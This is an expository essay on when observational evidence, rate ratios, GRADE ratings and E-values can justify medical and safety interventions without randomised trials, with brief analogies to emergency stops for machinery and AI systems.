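# When observational evidence can justify rarely needed safety interventions without randomised trials

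## Randomised trials and the paradox of effectiveness

In a randomised trial, chance decides who or what receives an intervention, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Doctors and regulators generally regard such trials as the best evidence that a treatment works. For some of the interventions they trust most, however, doctors rely on observational evidence (from cases in which nobody assigned the intervention by chance), long experience and an understanding of how the body works. These interventions include the electric shock that restarts a stopped heart and the incision that opens a blocked windpipe.

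Engineers rely on similar evidence for emergency devices that are almost never needed. The same problem now arises in decisions about whether to halt a running AI system in an emergency or cut off users' access to a model. How much this kind of evidence can justify depends on what a trial would have added.

### What randomisation does

In a randomised trial of a drug, investigators recruit patients with the condition it is meant to treat. They randomly assign each patient to a group that gets the drug or to a control group that gets a placebo or the existing treatment. They then follow both groups and count how many in each recover or die.

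The random split matters because of confounders, which are factors linked both to receiving the intervention and to the outcome. A confounder can create an apparent effect or hide a real one. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of cigarette lighters. People who carry them would probably have more strokes, even though lighters are harmless, because smokers carry lighters and smoking causes strokes.

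The usual confounder in studies of medical treatments is how ill the patient is. Doctors choose the treatment they think best for each patient, and *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?* explains that in intensive care this choice often depends on the severity of the illness. Severity then affects both who gets the treatment and who dies. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, and it can reverse a treatment's apparent effect.

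Suppose 2,000 patients have the same infection, half severely and half mildly. Without treatment, 60% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild cases die. A drug lowers those rates to 40% and 5%. Doctors sensibly give it to 800 of the severe cases and only 200 of the mild ones. The table compares the resulting deaths with those in a trial that gives the drug to half of each group.

| | Deaths among severe cases | Deaths among mild cases | All deaths |
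|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors choose: treated | 320 of 800 (40%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 330 of 1,000 (33%) |
| Doctors choose: untreated | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Chance decides: treated | 200 of 500 (40%) | 25 of 500 (5%) | 225 of 1,000 (22.5%) |
| Chance decides: untreated | 300 of 500 (60%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) |

When doctors choose who gets the drug, 33% of treated patients die compared with 20% of untreated patients, so the drug appears to increase deaths even though it saves lives in both kinds of patient. The death rate is 22.5% with the drug and 35% without it if patients are assigned at random.

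Anyone who had recorded severity could correct the doctors' figures by comparing severe cases with severe cases and mild with mild. Statistical adjustment is a more elaborate form of this comparison, and it fails when the records omit the relevant factor or measure it badly. *Appropriate empirical antibiotic therapy and mortality*, a study of patients with bloodstream infections, seems to be an example of this failure. The researchers at first found no benefit from giving an antibiotic suited to the infection, although they had used the common methods for preventing bias. Sicker patients had been more likely to get the right drug. When the researchers looked only at patients on a single antibiotic, a more uniform group, they found the expected benefit. Researchers who keep trying different subgroups until they find the expected answer can also mislead themselves, so this study is better evidence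 that adjustment can fail than that the second answer was correct.

Randomisation tends to balance both recorded and unrecorded factors, but not perfectly. In the example, each group would have within about 22 of 500 severe cases in 95% of trials. Having 22 more or fewer severe cases changes a group's death rate by roughly one percentage point, while the true difference is 12.5 points. Small trials are much less reliable. With 20 patients, ten of them severe cases, one group gets seven or more of the severe cases about 18% of the time.

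The philosopher of science John Worrall (2007), in *Evidence in Medicine and Evidence-Based Medicine*, notes that guides to trials tell investigators to check their groups for imbalances after randomising. He asks how people who accept that known factors can end up unbalanced can still claim that randomisation controls for unknown ones. His objection still allows the more modest claim that a big imbalance in any one factor is improbable in a large trial, and a statistician can calculate how improbable. Randomisation also doesn't show how a treatment will affect patients unlike those in the trial. Worrall's example is benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug that did very well in trials restricted to people aged 18 to 65. It was taken off the market after a number of older patients who took it died of liver and kidney failure.

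### Why trials rank highest

Evidence-based medicine, a movement named in the early 1990s, turned these ideas into a working rule for doctors. Its proponents publish rankings of evidence, and Howick (2011), in *The Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine*, reduces the many versions to a few claims. Randomised trials, and systematic reviews of these trials, generally give stronger support than observational studies. Both kinds of study give stronger support than expert judgement or mechanistic reasoning, which means inferring that a treatment will work from evidence about the steps that produce its result.

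Mechanistic reasoning and expert judgement rank low as evidence because they have misled doctors before. Doctors bled their patients for centuries and presumably believed that they saw it help. Worrall describes more recent cases. Surgeons used to treat glue ear, a build-up of fluid in a child's middle ear, by inserting a small valve called a grommet to equalise the pressure so that the fluid could drain. The reasoning was good, but a controlled trial indicated that the condition cleared up just as fast without the valve. Obstetricians were sure from experience that routine monitoring of the baby's heart during labour was worthwhile, but they had no unmonitored births for comparison. A randomised trial that included some showed that monitoring led to more caesarean sections and no fall in infant deaths. Drugs that calmed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack also had a plausible mechanism,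 but a trial showed that they raised mortality.

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* lists 396 medical reversals, cases in which a trial contradicted an established practice. The count has no useful denominator, because investigators tend to test the practices they doubt and editors choose which results to print, as the review acknowledges. We therefore cannot infer from it how many untested practices would fail.

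### Howick's paradox

Worrall thinks that accepted treatments without a trial far outnumber the failures that inspired the evidence-based medicine movement. Howick, a philosopher of medicine, uses the term "paradox of effectiveness" for the fact that many of the treatments people trust most have never been supported by any kind of randomised trial. His examples are automatic external defibrillation for a stopped heart, tracheostomy (an opening cut into the windpipe) for a blocked airway, the Heimlich manoeuvre for choking, epinephrine injections for severe anaphylactic shock, rabies vaccines, and penicillin for pneumonia. He contrasts these with the antidepressant Prozac, which beat placebo in some double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. When he wrote in 2011, researchers still hotly disputed whether Prozac did much beyond a placebo effect. The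 evidence hierarchy ranks the evidence for Prozac above that for the Heimlich manoeuvre, though hardly anyone would be more confident that Prozac works.

A judgement that a trial would be unethical contains a judgement about the evidence. A defender of trials could object that confidence without a trial is misplaced, and that only ethical scruples prevent us from getting the missing evidence. Worrall has a good answer. If doctors had no objective grounds for removing an inflamed appendix, they would have no reason to object to a trial in which some patients went without the operation. They would object fiercely, because they already have strong evidence that those patients would do worse.

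The argument holds only if that judgement is right, and refusals of trials are not always well founded. When researchers in Western Australia wanted to test epinephrine for cardiac arrest (a different use from anaphylaxis), four of the five ambulance services they had planned to include declined to take part because they would not withhold standard care. The American College of Cardiology's *Prehospital Epinephrine Use and Survival Among Patients With Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2014), which recounts the episode, describes the evidence for the drug's efficacy at that time as sparse and conflicting. The grounds for doctors' confidence therefore have to be stated and examined.

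The best-known statement of the paradox is a spoof by Smith and Pell (2003), *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*. They searched the medical databases for randomised trials of parachutes, found none, and proposed that the most radical champions of evidence-based medicine volunteer for a double-blind, placebo-controlled one. Yeh and colleagues later ran a parachute trial, described in the journal article *Clinical Animal Behaviour*. The spoof raises stock objections to observational evidence in a case where they are absurd. One is that death without a parachute is not certain, because people have survived falls of more than 10,000 metres. Another is that people who jump without a parachute probably have more psychiatric illness than those who wear one, so the parachute's apparent benefit might only reflect the better health of its users.

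In one serious example, women who took hormone replacement therapy had less heart disease in observational studies, which doctors took as a reason to prescribe it, but randomised trials then showed that it raised the risk. Smith and Pell conclude that the only options are to apply common sense in exceptional circumstances or to forbid parachutes outside a trial. This conclusion works as a joke but is a poor guide to practice, because prescribing hormone replacement also looked like common sense.

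Howick calls the spoof unfair, strictly speaking, because the movement always accepted that treatments with dramatic effects need no randomised trial. The record supports him. In their editorial *Evidence based medicine*, Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996), leading figures in the movement, called the randomised trial the "gold standard" for judging whether a treatment does more good than harm, but exempted successful interventions for otherwise fatal conditions and cases that cannot wait for a trial. The James Lind Library's *Dramatic effects*, a collection on the history of testing treatments, takes the same view and lists cases ranging from an ancient Egyptian instruction for treating a dislocated jaw to insulin and penicillin.

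Still, the view that critics attack does appear in the movement's own publications. Worrall quotes a standard textbook of the movement that advises readers to stop reading a study of a treatment if it was not randomised. Howick himself concedes that, with one recent exception, the published hierarchies of evidence kept placing randomised trials categorically at the top.

Worrall also criticises the exemption itself. Sackett's group had elsewhere exempted treatments with great "face validity", meaning ones that obviously work, such as restarting a stopped heart. Worrall objects that nothing in medicine is self-evident. If a treatment seems obviously effective, some body of evidence makes it seem so, and the task is to say what that evidence is and why it suffices. This seems right, and it is why the exemption cannot simply be extended to any emergency measure that sounds sensible. Howick proposes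 that a study should show an effect larger than the combined effect of plausible confounders.

### Three questions about an intervention that "works"

Before anyone can ask whether the evidence suffices, they have to know what it is evidence for. To say that an emergency intervention works may be to answer any of these questions:

- Does the intervention do its immediate job?
- Does doing that job prevent the final harm?
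- Is using it better than the alternatives, including doing nothing?

A defibrillator can restore a normal heartbeat, but the patient may still die in hospital or survive with severe brain damage. Dramatic observational evidence is usually strongest for the immediate effect, because the result follows within seconds or minutes and few other causes have time to intervene. Over the following weeks, many other causes also affect whether the patient survives and recovers.

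The answers can diverge widely, as they do for epinephrine in cardiac arrest. The drug's immediate purpose is to help restore circulation, and it does. In a Japanese registry of 417,188 cardiac arrests outside hospital, which the American College of Cardiology summarises, circulation returned before hospital arrival in 18.5% of patients who received the drug and 5.7% of those who did not. In the small trial that went ahead in Western Australia, with 601 patients, the corresponding figures were 23% and 8%.

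The effect on survival was less clear. In the unadjusted Japanese data, 5.4% of patients given epinephrine were alive after a month, compared with 4.7% of untreated patients. The researchers then compared treated patients with untreated ones who, based on the recorded data, had been about equally likely to get the drug. In that comparison, survival was lower in the treated group, at 5.1% against 7%, according to the medical publisher EBSCO. Fewer than one patient in twenty had received epinephrine, and the researchers could not tell why crews had chosen those patients.

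*A Randomized Trial of Epinephrine in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2018) later reported on 8,014 patients in the United Kingdom. At 30 days, 3.2% of those given epinephrine were alive, compared with 2.4% of those given a salt-water placebo. The trial found a small benefit where careful adjustment of an enormous observational data set had pointed to harm. Differences between the two countries' emergency care may account for part of the gap, but confounding by indication is the most obvious explanation.

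At hospital discharge, the trial's epinephrine group had 36 more survivors than the placebo group (126 against 90). It had 23 more survivors with severe neurological impairment and 13 more with a favourable recovery, though the difference in favourable recoveries could be due to chance. Whether this is a good result depends on how one values survival with severe impairment, which a trial cannot determine.

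The case for epinephrine also depends on what else ambulance services could do with their effort. UMEM's *The highly-awaited PARAMEDIC2 trial results are in*, a commentary for emergency doctors, gives the number of patients who must be treated for one to benefit as 112 for epinephrine and 5 for early defibrillation. The trial compared epinephrine only with placebo, so the two figures do not come from a direct comparison, but the gap between them is very wide.

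The same distinction applies to machinery. An emergency stop may halt a press every time but still act too late to save a hand. It may also save hands but halt production unnecessarily so often that workers disable it. These unnecessary stops are examples of false activation, the use of a safety intervention when no danger requires it. Counting successful stops does not show which ones were unnecessary.

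### What "rarely needed" means

A demand is an occasion when a safety intervention is needed. An intervention is rarely needed if demands are so infrequent that people must decide whether to rely on it after seeing few or none. By this definition, defibrillation is not rarely needed. Most people will never require it, but the Japanese registry recorded 417,188 cardiac arrests in four years, and doctors worldwide can observe what happens when a shock comes promptly, late or not at all.

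Effect size and rarity are therefore separate problems. Smaller effects take more cases to detect, and rarity limits how many cases there will be. Suppose that nine people in ten die without an intervention and one in ten dies with it. Twenty cases, split evenly between the two groups, would make chance an unlikely explanation for the difference. If the intervention is needed once a decade, collecting twenty cases would take two hundred years. Detecting an effect as small as that of epinephrine in cardiac arrest, with a trial the size of the British one, would take about eight thousand years at one case a year.

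A dramatic effect is thus useful as evidence only when there are cases in which people can observe it. Parachutes have been used in many jumps, but the evidence for a safety device that has never been needed in a real emergency is limited to tests, false activations and its designers' reasoning. Even when someone does use such a device and no disaster follows, the record seldom shows whether one would have happened without it.

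## Measuring an effect against what would have happened anyway

Nobody can observe what would have happened without an intervention (the counterfactual outcome), but for some conditions doctors can predict it with great confidence. A bead that has been stuck in a child's nostril for two hours will very probably still be there ten seconds later. If someone tries a remedy and the bead comes out within those ten seconds, little else could explain it.

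Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, list treatments that doctors had widely accepted without randomised trials, such as ether for anaesthesia and stitches for large wounds. They argue that observation alone can establish an effect if the signal-to-noise ratio is high, meaning that the effect is large relative to the change expected without treatment. They measure this with the rate ratio, which is the rate of an outcome with the intervention divided by its rate without it.

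### Three worked examples

A child came to a clinic with a plastic bead high up one nostril. The doctor asked for forceps, but the nurse suggested the "mother's kiss", in which the mother presses the clear nostril shut and blows into the child's mouth so that the air escapes past the bead. The bead came out easily.

The kiss takes less than ten seconds to work, so Glasziou and colleagues divide time into ten-second periods. With treatment, there was one removal in one period. For the time before treatment they assume two hours, or 720 periods, with no removals. Dividing by a rate of zero is impossible, so they replace the zero with half an event, a convention called the half correction:

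Rate ratio = (1 ÷ 1) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 720) = 1,440

The half is a compromise between no removals and one. If the bead had already come out once by itself, say in a sneeze, the count would be one instead of a half, and the ratio would still be 720.

If the kiss did nothing and the bead was going to come out at some random moment anyway, the probability of it coming out during the one treated period is about 1 in 720.

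The second example is laser treatment of a port-wine stain, a birthmark that can change during childhood but is stable afterwards. A single treatment takes about three months to show its effect. Suppose a stain has looked the same for ten years (120 months) and improves within three months of treatment:

Rate ratio = (1 ÷ 3) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 120) = 80

To address doubts about whether the stain had really changed, Glasziou and colleagues suggest photographing it every three months and asking examiners who do not know the dates to pick the best picture. This would remove one source of bias without randomisation.

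The third example is fundoplication, an operation for heartburn in which a surgeon wraps the top of the stomach around the gullet to stop acid from rising. In an early case series (a report on patients who all had the treatment, with no comparison group), 95% of patients had abnormal acidity and pressure tests before surgery and 5% had them afterwards. The ratio calculated from the exact numbers is 22, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.8 to 49.

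This last ratio compares the share of patients with an abnormal result before and after surgery, rather than counting periods of time. It is also more exposed to bias, because people tend to have operations when their symptoms are bad, and some would have improved anyway. Later studies make it hard to believe that this explains the improvement. Several years after surgery, only about 5% of patients had reflux symptoms, compared with all of them before, and their antacid use had fallen fivefold.

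### The two-part rule

Glasziou and colleagues accept that no calculation can settle how large an effect must be, and that the answer will always be a matter of judgement. They offer a rule of thumb with two conditions:

- The probability that the treated and untreated observations come from the same population is below 0.01.
- The rate ratio is above 10.

The first condition addresses chance and the second addresses confounders, because only implausibly strong confounders could produce so large a ratio by themselves. Hormone replacement therapy would easily have failed the second condition. Its illusory protection against heart disease amounted to a ratio of around 2, or 0.5 when expressed as the relative risk of heart disease.

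The port-wine example passes the second condition, on the rate ratio, but seems to fail the first, on chance. Ten years contain 40 three-month periods, so by the reasoning used for the bead, the probability that the improvement would follow the treatment by chance is about 1 in 40, or 0.025. In general, a single patient who goes through *n* unchanged periods before recovering gives a rate ratio of 2*n* and a probability of about 1 in *n*. The probability falls below 0.01 only after more than 100 periods, when the ratio is above 200. For a single patient, the condition on chance is therefore much harder to meet, and the rate ratio threshold of ten only starts to matter for groups. A second patient with the same history would be enough to meet the condition on chance, because the probability would fall to about 1 in 1,600.

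### Why some conditions are harder to judge

The calculation depends on a prediction of the untreated course, and some conditions are much more predictable than others. Glasziou and colleagues rank six classes from most to least predictable:

1. Stable, such as a port-wine stain or a lodged bead.
2. Progressive, such as a cataract or many cancers.
3. Spontaneously remitting, such as a cold or a viral rash.
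4. Fluctuating, such as rheumatoid arthritis, eczema or depression.
5. Episodic, such as migraine or asthma.
6. Probabilistic, which they define as "a possible future event", such as a stroke.

An improvement stands out in a stable condition, and even more so in a progressive one, where patients are expected to get worse. It is less noticeable in a cold, because nearly everyone recovers. If 90% of untreated patients are well within a week, no treatment can raise that proportion by more than a factor of 1.11, so a remedy would have to work far sooner than a week for anyone to notice it. With fluctuating and episodic conditions, patients usually seek treatment on a bad day, and the next day is likely to be better with or without treatment. The bead calculation does not account for this, because it assumes that the timing of the treatment was unrelated to when the bead would have moved anyway.

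In the first five classes the patient already has the condition, so the patient's own history can provide a comparison. But someone who takes a drug to prevent a first stroke has had no stroke before treatment and will most likely have none afterwards. If 2% of such people have a stroke each year without the drug, we would expect 98 out of 100 to go a year without one even if they were not treated.

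Even if the drug prevented every stroke, researchers would have to follow about 230 people with a 2% yearly risk for a year, and see no strokes, before the probability of that result by chance fell below 0.01. If the yearly risk were 1 in 10,000, they would need about 46,000 people. Both figures assume that the researchers know the untreated risk. They have to estimate it from other people, who may be sicker or healthier than those who take the drug, and this reintroduces confounding. Without an estimate of the untreated risk, they can't calculate how likely a year without strokes would have been without the drug.

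How confidently we can say what would have happened without an intervention depends on when somebody intervenes. Bystanders perform the Heimlich manoeuvre on a person who is visibly choking and will probably get worse. An operator who shuts down a chemical plant because the pressure is climbing is trying to prevent an explosion that might never have happened. Halting an AI system because it has started to behave suspiciously is like shutting down the plant. If no disaster follows, the operator learns little about whether the intervention prevented one, just as a patient who takes a drug to prevent strokes and has none for a year learns little about whether the drug worked.

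### How much the number can bear

The bead's ratio of 1,440 mostly reflects how long the child waited rather than how well the kiss works. The table shows what the ratio would have been for the same bead and the same puff of air after different waits. The last column gives the highest background rate of removal reasonably compatible with seeing no movement, defined as the rate at which the bead would have a 5% chance of staying put throughout the wait.

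| Wait with no movement | Ten-second periods | Rate ratio | Highest compatible background rate, per ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 | 12 | 39% |
| 10 minutes | 60 | 120 | 4.9% |
| 2 hours | 720 | 1,440 | 0.42% |
| 24 hours | 8,640 | 17,280 | 0.035% |

If a mother had waited a day instead of two hours before taking her child to the clinic, the treatment would have looked twelve times better. When no spontaneous removals occur, a longer wait only lowers the upper limit on the background rate. After two hours, the rate is probably below 0.42% per ten seconds, or about 1 in 240, but it could be 1 in 300 or one in a million. If the kiss works in 79% of children, the rate ratio is therefore probably at least 190, with no upper limit. The half correction gives one value from this range, chosen by convention.

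Investigators also choose the length of the treated period. Goodman (2007), in *Beware the "Texas sharp shooter" in rate ratios of progression*, calls the method appealing but warns of an error named after a marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. If the bead had come out after eight seconds, someone could have used eight-second periods and reported a ratio of 1,800. If it had taken 15 seconds, everybody present would still have credited the kiss. The remedy is to decide in advance how soon an improvement must follow to count. For the bead, this decision hardly affects the second condition, because the ratio stays above ten for any window shorter than 24 minutes. The condition about chance is stricter and requires a window of less than 72 seconds, which is still ample time for a puff of air to work.

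Glasziou and colleagues were themselves worried about selective reporting, because people are more likely to notice and report successes than failures. So they searched for a case series and found one in which the kiss had worked for 15 of 19 children. They thought this was enough to recommend the technique without randomised trials.

Other figures suggest that the early reports made the technique look more successful than it was. T. J. Slaton, a Kentucky doctor whose account appears in *A Simple Pneumatic Method of Removing Foreign Substances from the Nasal Cavity* (1891), claimed that a version in which the doctor does the blowing worked nine times out of ten. He also reported only one failure in ten years, so either he had treated only about ten children or one of his figures was wrong. Cook, Burton and Glasziou (2012) reviewed the published studies, all case reports and case series, in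 *Efficacy and safety of the "mother's kiss" technique*. The success rate was about 60%, according to a summary for doctors by the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM, 2012). *Ear, Nose, and Throat Foreign Bodies in the Paediatric Population* cites a prospective study that found a rate of 64.5%.

A fall in the success rate from 90% to about 60% matters to a doctor choosing between the kiss and forceps, but it hardly weakens the evidence that the kiss dislodges beads. The highest compatible background rate after a two-hour wait is about 1 in 240. The kiss would have to work in only about 1 child in 24 for its success rate to be just ten times that. For the 15 reported successes to represent a rate that low, doctors would have had to leave about 340 failures unreported.

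These objections undermine the figure of 1,440 but not the claim that the kiss removes beads. The port-wine ratio is less certain, because one patient's stain not changing for a decade is compatible with a background rate of improvement as high as 7% every three months. The laser's effect is still convincing because these stains are generally known not to fade in adults, and many treated patients improved.

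A high ratio is also a poor measure of how much good a treatment does. If survival rises from 1 in 1,000 to 15 in 1,000, the rate ratio is 15 and the effect may well be real, but 985 people in 1,000 still die. Glasziou and colleagues consider it obvious that fundoplication works, but still want trials to find out whether it works better than drugs or other operations. They also note that the effect of hearing aids on hearing is easy to detect, while the effect on a person's social life is slower and less predictable, and a randomised trial is the most reliable way to detect it.

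### Howick's general solution

The threshold of ten is a convention, and the examples show that it can be too strict or too lenient depending on what else might explain the result. Howick's more general requirement is that an effect must outweigh the combined effect of plausible confounders. He would apply this to every comparative study instead of using a fixed ranking of study designs.

Suppose researchers can think of three confounders, each of which could plausibly inflate the rate ratio by a factor of 1.5. If all three do so and their effects multiply, they could produce a ratio of about 3.4 even when the treatment does nothing. An observed ratio of 2 would then be no evidence of benefit. An observed ratio of 10 would leave a factor of about 3 that the confounders cannot explain, so the researchers could be fairly confident that the treatment works, although its true effect could be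 less than a third of what they saw.

Evidence that a treatment works depends on how far its effect exceeds the combined effect of the confounders. Randomisation widens this margin by shrinking the confounders' effect, but a very large treatment effect can also make the margin wide. The Heimlich manoeuvre can therefore have a wider margin without a trial than a drug that narrowly beats placebo in one. This resolves the paradox of effectiveness without making a special exception for parachutes.

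The requirement can therefore count against a randomised trial. Suppose patients in an antidepressant trial work out from side effects whether they are taking the real drug. Their expectations could then improve their mood, or just the way they report it. If the drug beats placebo by only a little, those expectations could account for the whole difference, even though the trial assigned patients at random.

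The weak point of Howick's principle is that someone has to judge which confounders are plausible and how strong each could be. People who already believe in a treatment are likely to list few of them. The surgeons who fitted grommets for glue ear, for example, presumably did not think natural recovery could explain what they saw. A fixed threshold, such as ten, is cruder but harder for an enthusiast to manipulate. Howick's principle seems to explain better why dramatic effects are convincing, but the threshold is a useful check on claims that the principle has been met. A new kind of intervention has no history of misleading results from which to set a threshold, so the number has to come from medicine.

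### GRADE's thresholds

Many panels that write medical guidelines rate their evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). An online GRADE Book, available since 2024, is replacing the GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook*. Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews, describes the GRADE Book as the official source. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a simplified version of GRADE that keeps its long-standing thresholds for large effects.

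Core GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low. A panel can then consider raising the non-randomised evidence according to its relative risk, which is the proportion of people with the outcome in the treated group divided by the proportion in the untreated group:

| Relative risk | Change to consider | Certainty if it started at low |
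|---|---|---|
| Above 2 or below 0.5 | Up one level | Moderate |
| Above 5 or below 0.2 | Up two levels | High |

A panel can raise its rating only if it has not already lowered it because of flaws in the studies, and if the result is precise enough that its whole confidence interval lies beyond the threshold. In an example from Guyatt and colleagues, a review of observational studies found that the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, with a confidence interval from 2.98 to 6.68. The whole interval is above 2, but not all of it is above 5, so the evidence merits a rise of one level, to moderate.

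GRADE accepts smaller effects than the rule of ten but is much stricter about the kind of study. A relative risk just above 5 can be enough for the highest rating, and hormone replacement, at around 0.5, is borderline for a moderate one. But a case series has no untreated patients from the same period, so panels almost always rate it very low. Comparing its results with historical controls, meaning earlier cases that did not receive the intervention, seldom helps, because researchers cannot adjust for differences between the two groups. The 15 successes in 19 children would therefore start at very low and not qualify for an upgrade, however large the ratio. The same is probably true of the before-and-after figures for fundoplication.

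Howick's requirement suggests a way to reconcile the two thresholds. GRADE applies its threshold of 5 to well-conducted studies with a comparison group, where researchers have usually adjusted for known confounders and the effect only has to outweigh the remaining bias. A case series has no such adjustment, so it makes sense to require a larger effect. On this reading, a threshold of 10 is reasonable when there is no comparison group, provided that the untreated course is as predictable as that of a lodged bead.

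Guyatt and colleagues say that a rapid effect, or a condition that gets relentlessly worse without treatment, can strengthen the argument for a higher rating. They also recognise that patients sometimes did so badly before a treatment, and so much better with it, that nobody thought a formal observational study worthwhile. Their examples include resuscitation after cardiac arrest and adrenaline (epinephrine) for anaphylactic shock. They set no numerical threshold for identifying these situations. The method of Glasziou and colleagues is useful here because people using it must state the background rate they are assuming.

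GRADE allows higher ratings for case series when the question is about harm. If a complication almost never occurs without the procedure, a good study of treated patients alone can provide high-certainty evidence. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 were hospitalised with bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. Hardly anyone has either complication in a given month without the procedure, so the study needed no control group. Engineers can use the same reasoning to measure the harm from a false activation. If a production line almost never halts by itself, they can attribute nearly all the output lost in an emergency stop to the stop.

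## How strong hidden bias would have to be

Howick's requirement still depends on somebody judging how strong an unrecorded confounder could plausibly be. A dispute about smoking in the 1950s led statisticians to a method that makes this judgement easier. They calculated how strong such a confounder would have to be to produce an observed effect by itself, then asked whether one that strong was likely to exist.

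### Fisher's gene

By the late 1950s researchers had found that cigarette smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers, but they could not ethically assign people to smoke to test whether smoking was the cause. The statistician R. A. Fisher, a pioneer of randomised experiments, suggested that a gene might both incline people to smoke and give them lung cancer, in which case smoking could be harmless.

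In *Smoking and lung cancer*, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (1959) replied by working out what properties such a gene would need. Suppose smoking is harmless and only carriers of the gene get lung cancer. Smokers will then have nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers only if they are nine times as likely to carry the gene. If some non-carriers also get cancer, those cases occur among smokers and non-smokers alike and dilute the difference, so the gene has to be even more unevenly distributed. It also has to raise the risk of cancer at least ninefold, because even if every smoker carried it and no non-smoker did, the ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' would only equal the ratio of carriers' risk to non-carriers'.

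If the gene is nine times as common among smokers as non-smokers, at most 11% of non-smokers can carry it. Zwahlen's *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (2009) reports that heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers. To explain that ratio, the gene would have to be 60 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers, so fewer than 2% of non-smokers could carry it. Cornfield and colleagues concluded that nobody had found or even suggested a factor with these properties.

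Researchers later found genetic variants that affect both smoking and lung cancer (Zhang and Small, 2026, *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*). Among people who smoke the same amount, having two copies of one such variant multiplies the odds of lung cancer by about 1.7. Fisher was right that such a gene might exist, but this one is much too weak to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Even if every smoker had two copies and no non-smoker had any, it could make smokers' risk look only about 1.7 times as high as non-smokers'.

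### The bounding formula

In his 1966 paper *Spurious effects from an extraneous variable*, the statistician Irwin Bross examined how large an apparent effect another variable can produce when the treatment does nothing. Schlesselman later gave a formula for the size of this spurious effect. It assumed a single yes-or-no confounder, and users had to guess how much the confounder raised the risk and how common it was in each of the two groups.

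Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, reduced the guesses to two and allowed for any number of confounders. Their formula uses the risk ratio, another name for the relative risk. Let *a* be the number of times more common the confounder is among people who had the exposure (such as smoking or a treatment), and let *b* be the number of times by which it multiplies the risk of the outcome. If the exposure has no effect, the largest risk ratio that the confounder can produce is:

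B = ab ÷ (a + b − 1)

The formula describes a worst case. For a yes-or-no confounder with *a* and *b* both equal to 10, the spurious ratio is largest when every exposed person and one in ten unexposed people have the confounder. If the risk without the confounder is 1 unit, the exposed group has an average risk of 10 units and the unexposed group has an average of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 units. The spurious ratio is therefore 10 ÷ 1.9, or about 5.3. If only half of the exposed group and 5% of the unexposed group had the confounder, the ratio would fall to 3.8.

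Most people would probably guess a limit much higher than 5.3. *The impossible confounder*, an analysis of covid-19 vaccines, uses a looser condition, that *a* times *b* must be at least as large as the observed ratio. Under that condition, the same confounder could explain a ratio of 100.

Researchers can use the formula to test a particular confounder. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (2014) reports data in which smokers died of coronary disease 1.7 times as often as non-smokers, and bad temper was 2.6 times as common among them. Bad temper is therefore common enough among smokers to be a possible explanation. But with *a* at 2.6, *b* would have to be about 3.0 for B to reach 1.7, so bad temper would have to roughly triple the risk of coronary death, which researchers could check.

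### The E-value

When nobody has a particular confounder in mind, one option is to assume that *a* and *b* are equal and solve for the value at which B matches the observed risk ratio, RR. VanderWeele and Ding named the answer the E-value in 2017:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A ratio below 1, which indicates a protective effect, is first inverted, so 0.5 becomes 2. The table gives the E-value for three observed ratios, along with an unequal pair of links that would also be enough to explain away the observed ratio.

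| Observed risk ratio | Both links must be at least | E-value (equal links) | An unequal pair that would suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.4 | 3 and 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 9.5 | 7.5 and 13 |
| 10 | 10 | 19.5 | 15 and 28 |

A hidden confounder's link to either the intervention or the outcome can be weaker than the E-value if its other link is stronger, as long as neither falls below the observed ratio. People often misread the E-value as a minimum for both links.

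These figures help explain the rule of ten. Glasziou and colleagues based it partly on simulations in which confounders generally had to be implausibly strong to produce ratios beyond 5 to 10. They also cite a comparison of control groups from different centres of the same trials, which found that modest confounding was very likely but confounding strong enough to produce such ratios was not.

Hidden bias would have to be even stronger to fully explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. One of the early studies found a risk ratio of 10.73, which has an E-value of about 21. Ding and VanderWeele calculate that if a confounder were associated with both smoking and lung cancer at a risk ratio of 10.73, smoking would still have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by at least 1.9 to account for the data.

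### Hormones and beta carotene

A ratio of around 2 misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy. Beta carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, seemed to protect people against cancer by about the same factor, according to Glasziou and colleagues, but randomised trials contradicted the finding.

The E-value for a ratio of 2 is 3.4. Few single habits or circumstances triple a person's risk of heart disease and are also three times as common among women who don't take hormones, but several weaker confounders can together produce the same ratio. Suppose that low income, lack of exercise and a poor diet each double the risk of heart disease, and that each affects 80% of women who don't take hormones and 40% of those who do. If the three occur independently within each group and their effects multiply, heart disease would be about 2.1 times as common among women who don't take hormones, even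 if hormones had no effect.

Any one of these disadvantages makes the risk among non-users 1.8 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.29, times as high as among users. The three together make it 1.29³, or about 2.1, times as high. The hormones would then appear to halve the risk of heart disease even if they had no effect. These numbers are invented, but none is far-fetched, so a ratio of 2 was weak evidence.

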